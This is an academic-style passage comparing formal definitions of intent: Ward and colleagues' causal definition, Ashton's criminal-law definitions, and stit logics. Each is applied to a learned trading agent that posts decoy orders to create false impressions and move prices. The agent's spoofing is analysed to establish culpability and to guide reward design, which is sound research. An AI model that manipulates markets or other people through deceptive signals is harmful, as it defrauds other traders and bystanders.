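The 2024 definition avoids this by means of a *contextual intervention*, which fixes a variable in some settings and leaves its usual equation in place in the others. An analyst can then guarantee that the viewer watches while awake without changing anything for the sleeping viewer. Suppose an agent follows policy π. It *intentionally causes* the outcomes of a set of variables **O** in a setting e if all of the following hold:

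1. There is a set of variables **Y** that includes **O**, and each variable Y in it has its own set of settings w^Y. The setting e belongs to the set for every variable in **O**.
2. For some policy π′ among the reference policies, E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U_{**Y**π|**W**}].
3. The inequality fails for every smaller part of **Y** and every smaller part of any w^Y.

U is the agent's total utility, and **W** is the collection of the sets w^Y. The left side of the inequality is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy, π. The right side is the utility it would expect from the reference policy if, in the chosen settings, each variable in **Y** still had the value that π would give it. If the right side is at least as large as the left, those outcomes are enough to explain why the agent preferred π.

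The addictive policy always earns 1, while a policy that always shows comedy earns 1 half the time, or 0.5 on average. If viewers who prefer drama were also guaranteed to watch, the comedy policy's average would rise to 1, matching the addictive policy, so the recommender intentionally causes those viewers to watch. Comparing the addictive policy with one that always shows drama gives the same result for viewers who prefer comedy. Guaranteeing that a sleeping viewer watches changes nothing, so the third condition excludes that setting.

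The definition also needs sets of variables to cover someone who has several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she also ends up on the newsletter list. Suppose each benefit is worth $60 to her and the donation costs $100, so giving is worth $80 overall. If she kept her money and one benefit were guaranteed, she would have $60, which is too little to change her mind. Two guaranteed benefits would be worth $120, which is enough. Every pair of benefits is therefore a smallest sufficient set, and Alice intends all three benefits because each belongs to such a pair. The newsletter is worth nothing to her and belongs to no such set, so she does not intend to receive it.

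### Applying it to the decoy

The natural reference policy for the decoy agent is the plain sale. The market maker has nothing to sell, so its reference policy is to post no order. The table shows what each reference policy would earn if one outcome of the actual policy were guaranteed in every setting.

| Guaranteed outcome | Decoy agent: plain sale would earn | Intended? | Market maker: no order would earn | Intended? |
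|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise (P) | $4.00 | Yes | $0 | No |
| Purchase (F) | −$1.00 | No | $1.00 | Yes |
| Withdrawal (W) | $0 | No | $0 | No |
| **Expected gain from the actual policy** | **$3.00** | | **$1.00** | |

The two agents get opposite results for identical orders only because their gain equations differ. An investigator therefore has to know how each agent makes its money.

The 2024 definition also does better than the "no economic sense" test, which the decoy passes when the exchange pays a $3 rebate for large orders. With the rebate, the decoy earns $6. The plain sale would earn only $4 if the price rise were guaranteed and only $3 if the rebate were guaranteed, but it would earn $7 if both were. Under the definition, the agent therefore intends the price rise as well as the rebate.

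The definition has a stranger result for individual occasions. Of the $4.00 that the price rise is worth, $3.60 comes from cases where nobody sells to the decoy (100 × $0.05 × 0.72), and $0.40 from cases where somebody does (100 × $0.05 × 0.08). The plain sale needs only $3.00 to match the decoy, so the first group of cases is enough. The third condition therefore excludes the second group, and under the definition the agent does not intentionally cause the price rise when somebody sells to the decoy.

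One might think this is reasonable because the agent loses $5 on those occasions. But that isn't why the definition excludes them. Guaranteeing the price rise under a plain sale spares the agent the unwanted purchases, which cost $1.00 on average, so price rises worth up to $1.00 are unnecessary for matching the decoy. Changing the cost of a purchase changes the answer, and not in a consistent direction:

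| Loss on each unwanted purchase | Expected gain from the decoy | Smallest sufficient sets of price rises | Intended when somebody sells to the decoy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4.00 | All rises together ($4.00) | Yes |
| $10 | $3.00 | Rises without a purchase ($3.60) | No |
| $37 | $0.30 | Rises without a purchase ($3.60), or rises with one ($0.40) | Yes |

Minimality is good at excluding outcomes that contribute nothing, such as the newsletter. But when several outcomes contribute, it finds a set just large enough to explain the choice, which may omit others the agent also gained from. If a prosecutor charged the agent over one of the omitted occasions, they would have to accept that it raised the price unintentionally, even though it posted the same order for the same profit and couldn't know in advance which kind of occasion it would be.

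A simpler rule might work better in court. It would require that the agent intended to affect the price in general, that its decision changed the price on the occasion in question, and that the change was to its advantage. This would include every price rise the decoy causes and exclude rises caused by takeover news.

### Causes, paths and incentives

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. Roughly, an actual cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened, possibly with some other facts held fixed. To see why, suppose the reference policy would have led to the same outcome in the same setting. Guaranteeing the outcome there would make no difference, so the setting could be dropped without affecting the inequality, which the third condition rules out. The reference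 policy must therefore lead to a different outcome in that setting, which makes the decision a cause.

The theorem is limited to the agent's own model because the agent may be mistaken about the world. In a philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not know the pedestrian was his uncle, so he didn't intend this death. Conversely, an agent that wrongly believes its decoys move the price can still act in order to move it. This fits the offence of attempted manipulation, which doesn't require an artificial price.

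By a further theorem, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the model's diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision to the outcome and on to its utility. If no path leads from the decision to the outcome, the outcome is the same under every policy. If no path leads from the outcome to utility, fixing the outcome doesn't affect the agent's utility. In either case, the outcome could be dropped from **Y**, so **Y** would not be minimal.

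A path makes intention possible but does not establish it. Ward and colleagues show that any diagram with such a path can be given equations under which the agent intends the outcome, for instance by having each variable on the path copy the one before it. In the decoy example, both the price rise and the purchase are on paths to the gain, but the agent intends only the price rise. The withdrawal is not on any such path, so no probabilities or prices could make it intended in this diagram. Because the spoofing statute concerns intent to withdraw, this definition alone can't establish the offence.

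Everitt and colleagues had already found the same criterion for a related concept, the *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has this incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, its expected utility would change if that variable alone behaved as it would have under a different decision. The decoy agent has one on the price and one on the purchase, since letting either behave as it would after a plain sale changes the expected gain. This incentive means that the agent's influence over a variable affects its utility, for better or worse. Intention also requires that influence to be a reason for the policy.

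These incentives cover only what an agent can influence. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) criticised an earlier concept under which a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so. Similarly, the decoy agent would profit if other traders always reacted to large orders, but it cannot control whether they do.

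The criterion can help design an agent as well as judge one. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, so that it no longer gains reward by changing the user's opinions. A trading firm could do something similar by rewarding its agent as if every share had sold at the price before the agent's first order. The price rise would then no longer affect the reward, and the decoy would lose $1 on average. But the agent must not be able to influence the benchmark price, and an agent that trades all day might raise later benchmarks with its earlier orders.

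### How far the answer depends on the model

What an agent intends can depend on which variables the model includes. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the bystander intends the collision but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if one variable covers both, the bystander intends the death. They consider the single-variable model appropriate for someone who can't imagine the collision without the death.

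The choice of variables also matters for rules about false signals. The decoy model has no variable for what other traders believe. Suppose we add one, B, which is 1 when they think there is a real buyer, and the price rises only when B is 1. If B is guaranteed to be 1, a plain sale raises the price in 80% of cases and earns $4.00. The agent therefore intends the false impression as well as the price rise, but an investigator would find this only if they included B in the model.

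Even a complete list of variables can hide something the agent wants. In another example from the 2018 paper, a student can study for an exam at a cost of 1. Studying gets her good grades worth 10, and the grades get her a job worth 10, for a total of 19. If the grades were guaranteed, she would also get the job, and would have 20 without studying. If only the job were guaranteed, she would have 10 without studying, which is less than 19. She therefore intends the grades but not the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates the grades as a means from the satisfaction they bring.

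The 2024 definition gives the same answer in the student's case, and it matters for manipulation. Suppose the decoy agent also holds a derivative that pays another $4.00 on average when the price rises, so the decoy is worth $7.00. If the price rise were guaranteed, the plain sale would be worth $8.00, more than the decoy. If only the derivative payment were guaranteed, the plain sale would be worth $4.00, less than the decoy. The agent therefore intends the price rise but not the payment, even though the payment is half of what the agent gains from the rise.

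Adding a variable that has no effects can also change the answer. Suppose the model also records which of the five weekdays it is. On each weekday, price rises without a purchase contribute $0.72 to the expected gain, and those with a purchase contribute $0.08. Four of the first kind and two of the second add up to $3.04, and leaving out any one of the six would bring the total below $3.00. These six therefore form a smallest sufficient set, so the agent now intends the price rise even when somebody sells to the decoy.

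**Reference policies.** Daniel, a philanthropist in the 2018 paper, values schools and clinics equally. He can fund five schools and four clinics, or two schools and five clinics, each with an overhead of 1. He chooses the first programme, which is worth 8 to him. If the reference set includes the second programme, he intends to affect only the schools, because if five schools were guaranteed whichever he chose, he would switch to the second and get 9. If the only reference action is doing nothing, he intends to affect both schools and clinics, which seems right.

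An alternative as profitable as the actual policy causes a worse problem. Suppose the decoy agent could get the same $3 by splitting its decoy into two orders. The original decoy earns no more than the split one, so the inequality holds without guaranteeing anything. The smallest sufficient set is then empty, and the agent counts as intending nothing. The 2018 definition uses the best action in the reference set, so adding the split decoy to that set is enough to produce this result. The 2024 definition requires only some suitable reference policy, so on the natural reading an investigator can still use the plain sale.

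A regulator should compare a suspect policy only with lawful ones. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly suggest including the socially expected action in the reference set. In their example, someone saves one person when he could have saved two by getting his new shoes dirty. If the only alternative in the set is doing nothing, he intends only to save that person. Adding the option of saving two shows that he also intended to keep his shoes clean.

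Both definitions need to know how good each outcome is for the agent, including outcomes that couldn't occur. Ashton asks whether a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance should get the utility of the payment in a world where the insurer pays but the plane never explodes. The same oddity arises in the decoy model, where checking whether the agent intends the purchase means giving it shares from an order it never posted. The agent's gain can still be calculated in the model by charging $10 for those shares, but a real trading account has no such figure.

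A more practical problem is that the market can change after training while the policy stays frozen. Suppose other traders learn to ignore large orders, so the chance that they react falls from 80% to 10%. The decoy now loses $0.50 on average, but the agent still shows it every time. In a model of the new market, the plain sale is already better without guaranteeing any outcome, so the agent intends nothing. In a model of the market where it trained, the agent still intends to raise the price. The old market seems the better choice because the policy was learned there, but someone has to make that choice for the agent.

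**Computation.** Finding the smallest sets can also require a lot of computation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that their problem is very hard in general, but manageable if only a few outcomes affect the agent's utility. The 2024 definition adds a search over sets of settings. The decoy example has four settings, which give 16 possible sets for each variable. A market with twenty yes-or-no background factors has more than a million settings, and the number of possible sets has over 300,000 digits. Ward and colleagues concede that checking every smallest set is infeasible in practice.

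### Other definitions from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still don't agree on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this an open problem and notes that a standard textbook on multiagent systems described the attempt to define intention formally as "the road to hell". It classifies Ward and colleagues' work as a theory that treats intentions as instrumental goals, alongside older theories based on plans and commitment.

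*Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) defines intention by what a strategy leads to. An agent plans an event with probability p if its strategy makes the event happen with that probability. In a variant with utilities, the agent stays committed only while its utility remains above some level. Under the probabilistic definition, the agent in the decoy example plans the withdrawal with probability 0.9, the price rise with 0.8 and the purchase with 0.1. The market maker gets the same figures. The definition may help predict what an agent will do and, unlike the causal definitions, it covers the withdrawal, but it can't distinguish an aim from a side effect.

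*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the causal definition but applies it to the design of an algorithm. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This works for a program built to deceive. But the designer of the decoy agent chose the architecture to make money and had never heard of decoys, so nobody intended the price rise at the level of design.

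*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) starts from a legal account by the philosopher Antony Duff. Someone acts with the intention to bring about a result if they want it, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This does not require planning, so a model-free agent could qualify. If training rewards a result directly, it is plausible to say that the agent wants it, and training makes the actions that lead to it more likely. The decoy agent is rewarded for profit, so on this account one would still have to show that it wants the price rise as a means to profit.

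The same paper questions whether a model-free agent has beliefs at all, since it has no model of what its actions lead to. This is also a problem for the 2024 definition, which depends on the agent's own model. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, which replaces the agent's model with observations of how its policy changes when the environment changes.

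## Known side effects and planned later acts

Suppose the decoy example includes a bystander, a trader who has bet on a falling price and left an order to buy if the price rises, to limit the loss. In 99% of the cases where the decoy raises the price, the rise triggers this order and the bystander loses money. The decoy agent earns nothing from that loss. Under the 2024 definition, the agent doesn't intend the loss, even if it knows the loss will almost always follow, because a plain sale would be no more profitable if the bystander's loss were guaranteed to follow it.

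A criminal court might take a harsher view than a definition of intent that covers only aims. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) bases its definitions on criminal law, mostly British. They cover known side effects and plans for later acts as well as aims.

### Intent as criminal law sees it

On Ashton's account, an agent *directly intends* a result by an action if it meets four conditions:

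1. **Free agency.** It could have chosen a different action.
2. **Knowledge.** It can observe or infer the result.
3. **Foreseeable causality.** By its own current estimate, the action can cause the result.
4. **Aim.** Either it aims at the result or desires it (explicit aim), or some other available action was, by its own estimate, less likely to cause the result (implicit aim).

Under *means-end intent*, an agent that directly intends a result also directly intends any effect of its actions that is necessary for that result. An English court applied this idea in 1960 to a man who had bribed a mayor. It held that he intended to corrupt a public official, even though his aim was to expose corruption.

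Whether an outcome counts as "necessary" can depend on how the analyst describes the agent's goal. If the exchange pays the decoy agent a $3 rebate for posting a large order, the agent can make a profit without any price rise. The rise is therefore unnecessary if the goal is "a profit", but necessary if the goal is "more than $3". The 2024 definition avoids this choice by measuring how much each outcome contributes.

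In Ashton's sense, a program can have intentions only if ten requirements hold. About half concern its surroundings, which must include a world with a measurable state, usable notions of probability and cause, and an accepted causal model that a court can use to check the agent's own. The agent must be able to choose actions that change the state, predict their results with its own causal model, and prefer at least one state to others. It also needs a plan, which is a sequence of actions that is predictable before the first one, though it may depend on what happens along the way. A frozen policy easily qualifies, but an agent that explores at random does not, and Ashton thinks it can hardly intend results that it is acting to discover.

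Ashton also lists twelve properties that a legally usable definition should have. The causal definitions have several of them, such as treating means as intended, but they differ from the law on likelihood, success and commitment.

A directly intended result has to be foreseeable to the agent, but it need not be likely. An assassin who fires from very far away, knowing the shot will probably miss, still intends to kill. If intent required a likely result, people could attempt long shots with impunity. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win, but Ashton finds this strange only before the person has bought the ticket.

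Ashton judges intent at the moment of acting, when the outcome is still open, so the agent doesn't have to succeed either. Ward and colleagues define what an agent intentionally causes in a given setting, so the outcome has to occur in that setting. In the 20% of cases where other traders ignore the decoy, the agent intended a price rise by Ashton's definition but didn't intentionally cause one by Ward and colleagues' definition. Ashton's definition therefore suits the offence of attempted manipulation.

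Commitment matters for acts the agent has yet to perform. Ward and colleagues expressly leave out intentions for the future, which is one reason their definition can't cover cancelling an order.

### The unreliable bomb

An agent *obliquely intends* a side effect if it intends some other result by its action and estimates that the action will almost certainly cause the side effect, or will almost certainly cause it if the intended result comes about.

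Ashton illustrates the second way with a person who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomb explodes with probability p, which may be tiny, so the probability that planting it kills everyone on board is only p. But the bomber intends the explosion as a means to the payout, and an explosion would certainly kill them. The bomber therefore obliquely intends the deaths, however small p is, as long as it is above zero.

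Without the second way, bombers could offer as a partial defence that their bomb was badly made. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, has this gap as written. It says people cause a result knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it, which isn't true of someone whose bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding.

If the bomb turns out to be a dud, the bomber's intent is unchanged, because the bomber didn't know that when planting it. The same holds if the police sold the bomber a fake. The real probability of an explosion is then zero, but intent depends on the bomber's own estimate, which is above zero.

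The bystander's loss has the same structure. The decoy raises the price in 80% of cases, and the rise triggers the bystander's order in 99% of those, so the loss follows the decoy in 79.2% of all cases (0.8 × 0.99). Suppose "almost certain" means more than 95%.

| Side effect | Probability after the decoy | Probability if the price rises | Obliquely intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander's loss | 79.2% | 99% | Yes |
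| Purchase | 10% | 10% | No |
| Withdrawal | 90% | 90% | No |

### Adding side effects to the causal definitions

In the companion paper on oblique intent, Ashton adds this idea to the definitions of 2015 and 2018. Let a be the action, Y a result that the agent intends by it, and X some separate result. The agent obliquely intends X if

P(X | a) > C  or  P(X | a, Y) > C,

where C is a threshold between 0 and 1. Ashton doesn't fix its value. At 95% the decoy agent obliquely intends the bystander's loss, and at 99% it just escapes.

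Neither probability involves the agent's utility. In Ashton's version of the plane case, the payout is worth 100 to the owner, an afternoon's shopping is worth 1, and the deaths have some negative value. An analyst needs these figures to show that the owner directly intends the payout, but needs only the probabilities to show that the owner obliquely intends the deaths, however much the owner regrets them. Ashton expects this to make oblique intent easier to apply where the law accepts it.

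The advantage is limited because the second inequality requires the analyst to know what Y is. An investigator who wrongly believed that the decoy agent wanted to buy shares would take Y to be the purchase. The bystander's loss would then have a probability of 79.2% given Y, and the finding would no longer hold. *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* (2022) argues more generally that an algorithm has side effects only once its purpose is known. Only the first inequality can be applied without knowing the purpose, and the bystander's loss doesn't satisfy it.

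The inequalities also leave out causation, which Ashton's verbal definition includes. Suppose a news site reports that traders are nervous on exactly the days when they would react to a large order. The site has then carried such a report whenever the decoy raises the price, so the report has a probability of 1 given the rise. By the second inequality, the agent obliquely intends the report, even though it can't influence it. A simple fix would be to count a result only if it would not have happened in the same setting under a reference policy. If that policy is a plain sale, the report still appears but the bystander's order stays dormant, so only the bystander's loss would count.

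### Cancelling as a later act

Oblique intent may not distinguish a market maker's cancellations from a spoofer's. The withdrawal in the table, at 90%, falls short of the threshold, but real traders often cancel far more than that. A market maker that cancelled 98% of its orders would pass a 95% threshold on the first inequality and so count as intending to cancel, as a spoofer would.

The English criminal lawyer J. C. Smith argued that people don't obliquely intend a result if their purpose is to avoid it. His example is a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury, because the fire would kill the child. Ashton accepts this exception. It would cover a market maker, which posts an order to trade and fails if the order is cancelled, but not the decoy agent. The formula in the companion paper doesn't fully capture the exception, because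 it requires only that the side effect and the intended result be different variables. The withdrawal and the purchase are different variables even though one rules out the other.

Cancelling is in any case something the agent does later, which makes *ulterior intent* a more natural fit. On Ashton's definition, an agent that posts an order has ulterior intent to cancel it if:

1. it can foresee a later state in which it would cancel the order intentionally, and
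2. it is already committed to cancelling should that state occur.

The first condition comes from the legal scholar John Child, who illustrates it with two hunters. If they agree that one of them will shoot whatever comes out of the bushes, without knowing what it is, a resulting death is at most reckless killing. If they agree that he will shoot even if he recognises a person, he will be killing intentionally when he shoots, and they both already intend that. In trading, the condition excludes orders that the exchange removes automatically at the end of the day.

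A plan to act only in a certain later state can still be an intention, however unlikely that state is. In *Holloway v. United States*, a carjacker argued that he had not intended to kill anyone because he would have done so only if the driver refused to hand over the keys. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, though other courts have accepted similar ones. A spoofer who would cancel his order only if nobody traded against it first is in much the same position.

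The second condition is easy to check for a frozen policy. An investigator can give the policy a state in which its shares have sold and its buy order still stands, and see whether it cancels the order. If it does, it will cancel whenever that state arises, or with a known probability if the policy is partly random. Ashton notes that proving such a commitment in a person is much harder.

The commitment condition is perhaps too easy for a frozen policy to meet. Among people, commitment separates a settled intention from a plan they may still drop, but a frozen policy no longer changes, so it is committed to everything it would ever do. If its owner lets it keep learning, the commitment becomes uncertain again, which gives a firm that fears prosecution an odd reason not to freeze its agent.

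Ashton concludes that, under the UK law of attempts, an agent with ulterior intent to commit a crime would arguably be committing one as soon as somebody switched it on. But an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and a court could well decide that switching on a trading program is only preparation.

The market maker meets both conditions too. It can foresee that nobody will sell to it, and its frozen policy will then cancel its order. Ashton's definition of ulterior intent to cancel therefore can't distinguish an honest market maker from a spoofer.

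The market maker and the decoy agent cancel for different reasons, though, and a more detailed model of the market would show this. The market maker wants to buy as long as it can resell at a profit, so it cancels when bad news makes that unlikely. The decoy agent cancels once its own 100 shares have sold, even if no news has made buying less attractive since it posted the order. It would also cancel early if somebody seemed about to sell to it, which is when the market maker has most reason to keep its order.

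Neither habit is conclusive. Dealers sometimes withdraw as a seller approaches because they suspect that the seller knows something they don't, and an honest trader who is willing either to buy or to sell may cancel one order when the other trades. A better test is whether the agent, when it posted the order, could foresee any state in which it would welcome a trade. The market maker would welcome a trade in every setting, while the decoy agent never would. The decoy is worth posting only because the agent can cancel it. If orders had to stand until someone traded with them, the decoy would lose $6 on average ($4 from the higher price less $10), and the agent would do better to sell without it. The market maker would earn $10 every time under the same rule.

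Preparation for a trade is also useful evidence of intent. The contract scholar Gregory Klass, whom Ashton cites, distinguishes conditions that a planner takes for granted from those it leaves open and must prepare for. A market maker keeps enough cash to pay for the shares it has offered to buy, whereas an agent that regularly bids for more than it could pay for is behaving as though nobody will accept.

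### The implicit aim clause

Under the implicit half of the fourth condition, an agent aims at any result that some alternative would have made less likely. The plain sale never hurts the bystander or leads to an unwanted purchase, so the decoy agent directly intends both the bystander's loss and its own purchase of shares on which it will lose $10. The bomber directly intends the deaths, so almost no cases are left for oblique intent. Even some recklessness becomes direct intent, because someone who drives to work when they could have taken the train has foreseeably raised the chance of hitting a cyclist.

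Ashton notices part of the problem, pointing out that a self-driving car that always minimised bad outcomes might never leave the garage. The defence of the clause is that it reflects what courts do, which is to infer a defendant's aim from the act because they can't observe it directly. If somebody fires a gun they know is loaded at another person's head, nobody needs further proof that they meant to do harm.

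Gervais and Nay (2026) support this picture of the law in *The Phantom Agent*, arguing that legal intent has never been a simple report on inner states and that courts routinely infer it, impute it and even treat it as a fiction. But the gun example is convincing because it is hard to think of another reason for firing. The decoy agent has an obvious reason to risk an unwanted purchase, which is the higher price. A jury can weigh that explanation, but the clause makes the inference automatic.

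Ashton later dropped the clause. One replacement is to ask whether the agent would choose another action if this one could no longer produce the result. With the price rise ruled out, the decoy agent would sell plainly, so it aims at the rise. With the purchase ruled out, it would still show the decoy, so it doesn't aim at the purchase. Both answers are right, but the replacement fails in the same way as the "no economic sense" test. Once the exchange pays the rebate, the agent would show the decoy even if the price couldn't rise, so it no longer counts as aiming at the rise.

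### Foresight without a forecast

All of Ashton's definitions rely on the agent's own estimates. The frozen Q-learning agent has a value for each option, but no estimate that the price will rise in 80% of cases or that 99% of those rises will trigger the bystander's order. Ashton acknowledges that model-free agents may not explicitly predict the results of their actions, and that an algorithm might exploit poor forecasts to avoid counting as intending a crime.

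Ashton answers that such agents plan implicitly. In Q-learning, the estimate for an action includes the value of the state it leads to, so over many trials the rewards of later steps raise the estimates of earlier ones. An agent can therefore learn to post an order now because of a sale several steps later, without ever listing the steps. *Towards Responsible AI* also describes learned agents as planning implicitly, though experiments would have to show whether their networks contain anything like a plan.

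Even if Ashton is right about planning, the agent still lacks a forecast, and this matters most for side effects. The price rise affected the rewards during training, so it had some influence on the estimate, but the bystander's loss never affected the rewards, so the agent had no reason to learn about it. Oblique intent may therefore be the hardest kind to find in a model-free agent, even though it is supposed to be easier to establish because it needs no utility function.

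*Operational Agency* (2026) ties foreseeability to a system's ability to model its environment and estimate likely outcomes before it acts. The Q-learning agent would fail that test. The paper would also treat developers as knowing the risks that their training data reflects, which shifts the inquiry from the agent to its developers.

An investigator could instead take the missing probabilities from the agent's training records. If the bystander's order was triggered in 99% of the price rises in those records, the agent had at least been exposed to the pattern. But this replaces what the agent foresaw with what a competent observer would have foreseen. English law judged murder defendants by a similar standard after a 1961 decision, but soon abandoned it because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

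## Intention in logics of seeing to it that

Criminal law treats a person who merely causes harm differently from one who knows about it or aims at it. Stit logics, short for "sees to it that", can express these grades of fault as formulas. Philosophers created stit to describe what an agent's choice guarantees, and computer scientists have connected it to reinforcement learning.

### What a choice guarantees

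A stit model is a tree of possible futures. Each branching point is a *moment*, and each complete path through the tree is a *history*. An action rules out some histories and leaves others open, so the logic represents a choice as the set of histories it leaves open. In the decoy example the agent chooses at a single moment, and there are five histories:

```
               +-- h1  price rises, nobody sells to the decoy   0.72    $5
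               |
    decoy -----+-- h2  price rises, somebody sells to it        0.08   -$5
   /           |
  /            +-- h3  price flat, nobody sells to it           0.18    $0
 m             |
  \            +-- h4  price flat, somebody sells to it         0.02  -$10
   \
    plain sale --- h5  price flat, no decoy                     1.00    $0
```

The last two columns show the probability of each history once the agent has chosen, and the agent's gain.

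Let α stand for the agent. The formula [α]φ, "the agent sees to it that φ", is true on a history if φ is true on every history in the same choice. On h1, the agent sees to it that a large buy order appears, because the order appears on all of h1 to h4. It doesn't see to it that the price rises, even though the price does rise on h1, because the price stays flat on h3 and h4, which belong to the same choice. By this definition the decoy agent never sees to it that the price rises, although an agent that chooses a plain sale sees to it that the price stays flat.

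Hardly any trader can guarantee a price, so the definition needs adjusting for markets. Some stit logics apply the operator to groups. The agent and the other traders together see to it that the price rises, but this counts the deceived traders as helping to bring about the deception. It works better to put a probability inside the formula, so that the agent sees to it that the price has at least a 0.8 probability of rising.

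An agent can also count as seeing to a result that it could not have prevented. The agent sells its 100 shares on all five histories, so whatever it does, it sees to it that they are sold. Logicians often exclude such cases by adding a condition, for example that the agent could have prevented the result.

### Knowledge and grades of fault

To represent knowledge, the model also specifies which situations the agent can't tell apart. A situation is a moment together with a history. The agent knows φ, written Kφ, if φ is true in every situation it can't distinguish from the actual one. It can't distinguish between the histories that its own choice leaves open. The decoy agent can therefore know that it is showing an order, but not whether the price will rise this time.

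*Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen 2009, published in a journal in 2011) defines knowingly doing something as K[α]φ. Suppose a train passenger unknowingly carries a dangerous infection and sits down next to somebody who catches it. The passenger sees to it that the neighbour falls ill, but not knowingly, so Broersen concludes that this is not a voluntary criminal act.

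The paper then defines several kinds of duty. Under each, a violation occurs if the agent fails in a certain way, and the grades of fault differ in what counts as failing. In the table, φ is "the price stays flat", and the decoy agent knows how its market works.

| Grade of fault | The agent fails if | Formula | Does the decoy agent fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | it doesn't guarantee a flat price | ¬[α]φ | Yes |
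| Recklessness | it doesn't knowingly guarantee a flat price | ¬K[α]φ | Yes |
| Between recklessness and knowledge | it knows that it isn't guaranteeing a flat price | K¬[α]φ | Yes |
| Knowledge | it knowingly guarantees that the price moves | K[α]¬φ | No |

The formula for recklessness seems too broad. It covers an agent that is unaware its order could move the price, whereas recklessness in law requires awareness of the risk. The next formula down is closer to the legal idea. None of the four formulas uses probabilities, so they treat an order with a 1% chance of moving the price the same as one with a 99% chance. The decoy agent avoids the last grade only because other traders sometimes ignore the decoy.

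Broersen also defines duties that apply only if the agent knows it is committing a violation. The decoy agent, which received no information about the rules, would have no such duty.

The paper leaves out acting purposefully, the highest grade and the one the spoofing ban requires, because the logic does not represent goals or intentions. Broersen addressed this grade in *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (2011), which separates what an agent objectively does from what it believes it is doing and what it intends to do.

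When an agent knows something also matters. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) distinguishes what an agent knows before choosing, once it has chosen, and after the event, as well as knowing how to do something. A spoofing case would depend on what the trader knows once they have chosen, because they must intend to cancel the order when they place it.

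### Intentions written into the model

In *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) combines operators for action, knowledge, intention and obligation in one logic. Each intention is a set of situations that the agent considers possible before it chooses. The agent intends φ, written Iφ, if φ is true throughout at least one of these sets. For example, the decoy agent intends the price to rise if {h1, h2} is one of its intentions.

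The formulas for the three main grades build on one another. The symbol ◊ means that something is possible at the moment of choice.

| Grade | Formula |
|---|---|
| Causing φ | [α]φ ∧ ◊[α]¬φ |
| Knowingly causing φ | K[α]φ ∧ ◊K[α]¬φ |
| Intentionally causing φ | K[α]φ ∧ I[α]φ ∧ ◊K[α]¬φ |

An agent intentionally causes φ, then, if it knowingly sees to it that φ, intends to see to it that φ, and could have knowingly prevented φ. The decoy agent may satisfy this for showing the order, but not for the price rise, which it can't guarantee. At most it can be responsible for the rise in what Ramírez Abarca calls the passive form, which covers omissions. The price rises, and the agent knowingly and intentionally refrains from preventing it:

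φ ∧ K¬[α]¬φ ∧ I¬[α]¬φ ∧ ◊K[α]¬φ

It is odd to describe a manipulator as someone who let the price rise. The passive form also can't distinguish the result the agent wanted from the accident it was trying to avoid. On h2 somebody sells to the decoy, which costs the agent $10. Any intention that involves showing the decoy is an intention not to rule out such a purchase, so the agent counts as intentionally letting it happen.

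Side effects cause difficulty for the intention operator too. If the agent intends the price rise, and a bystander loses money on every history where the price rises, the agent also intends the bystander's loss. This conclusion no longer follows if even one history has the rise without the loss. Under the causal definition of intention, the loss is unintended in both cases, because it is no part of the agent's reason. *A Stit Logic of Intentionality*, which introduced the operator, defends the result for consequences that are strictly unavoidable. Philosophers often discuss a patient who intends to have a tooth filled but not to be in pain. The paper replies that if every possible filling were painful, and the patient knew this for certain, it would be hard to say that they didn't intend the pain.

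A more serious problem for testing a learned policy is that the analyst supplies the intentions as part of the model. Ramírez Abarca requires only that any two intentions can be fulfilled together and that the agent knows what it intends. Neither condition depends on the agent's payoffs or policy. One analyst can therefore give the decoy agent the intention {h1, h2}, so that it intends the price rise, while another gives it {h2, h4}, so that it intends the purchase. Both models are valid, and the logic gives no reason to prefer the first.

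This matters less for the symbolic AI systems that Ramírez Abarca (2023) had in mind. The doctoral thesis *Logics of Responsibility* assumes goal-directed agents with mental states and aims to help people design and verify such systems. For a belief-desire-intention program, an analyst could copy the intentions from the program's own store. For a frozen policy, the analyst would need another method, such as the causal definition or an experiment on the policy's behaviour. Knowledge is somewhat easier to supply, because the policy can't distinguish two situations that give it identical inputs, which at least limits what it could know.

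When an agent's intentions have been established by other means, the logic helps to show what follows from them. Intentions must be compatible, so a prosecutor can't claim both that an agent intended its order to trade and that it intended to withdraw the order untraded. The market maker's plan to buy if a seller arrives and otherwise withdraw is consistent, because it is a single intention that can be fulfilled differently in different histories. Because the formulas distinguish the grades, an investigator also can't treat proof of one as proof of another. Evidence that an agent knew its order would appear doesn't show that it intended the order to appear, let alone that it intended the price to rise.

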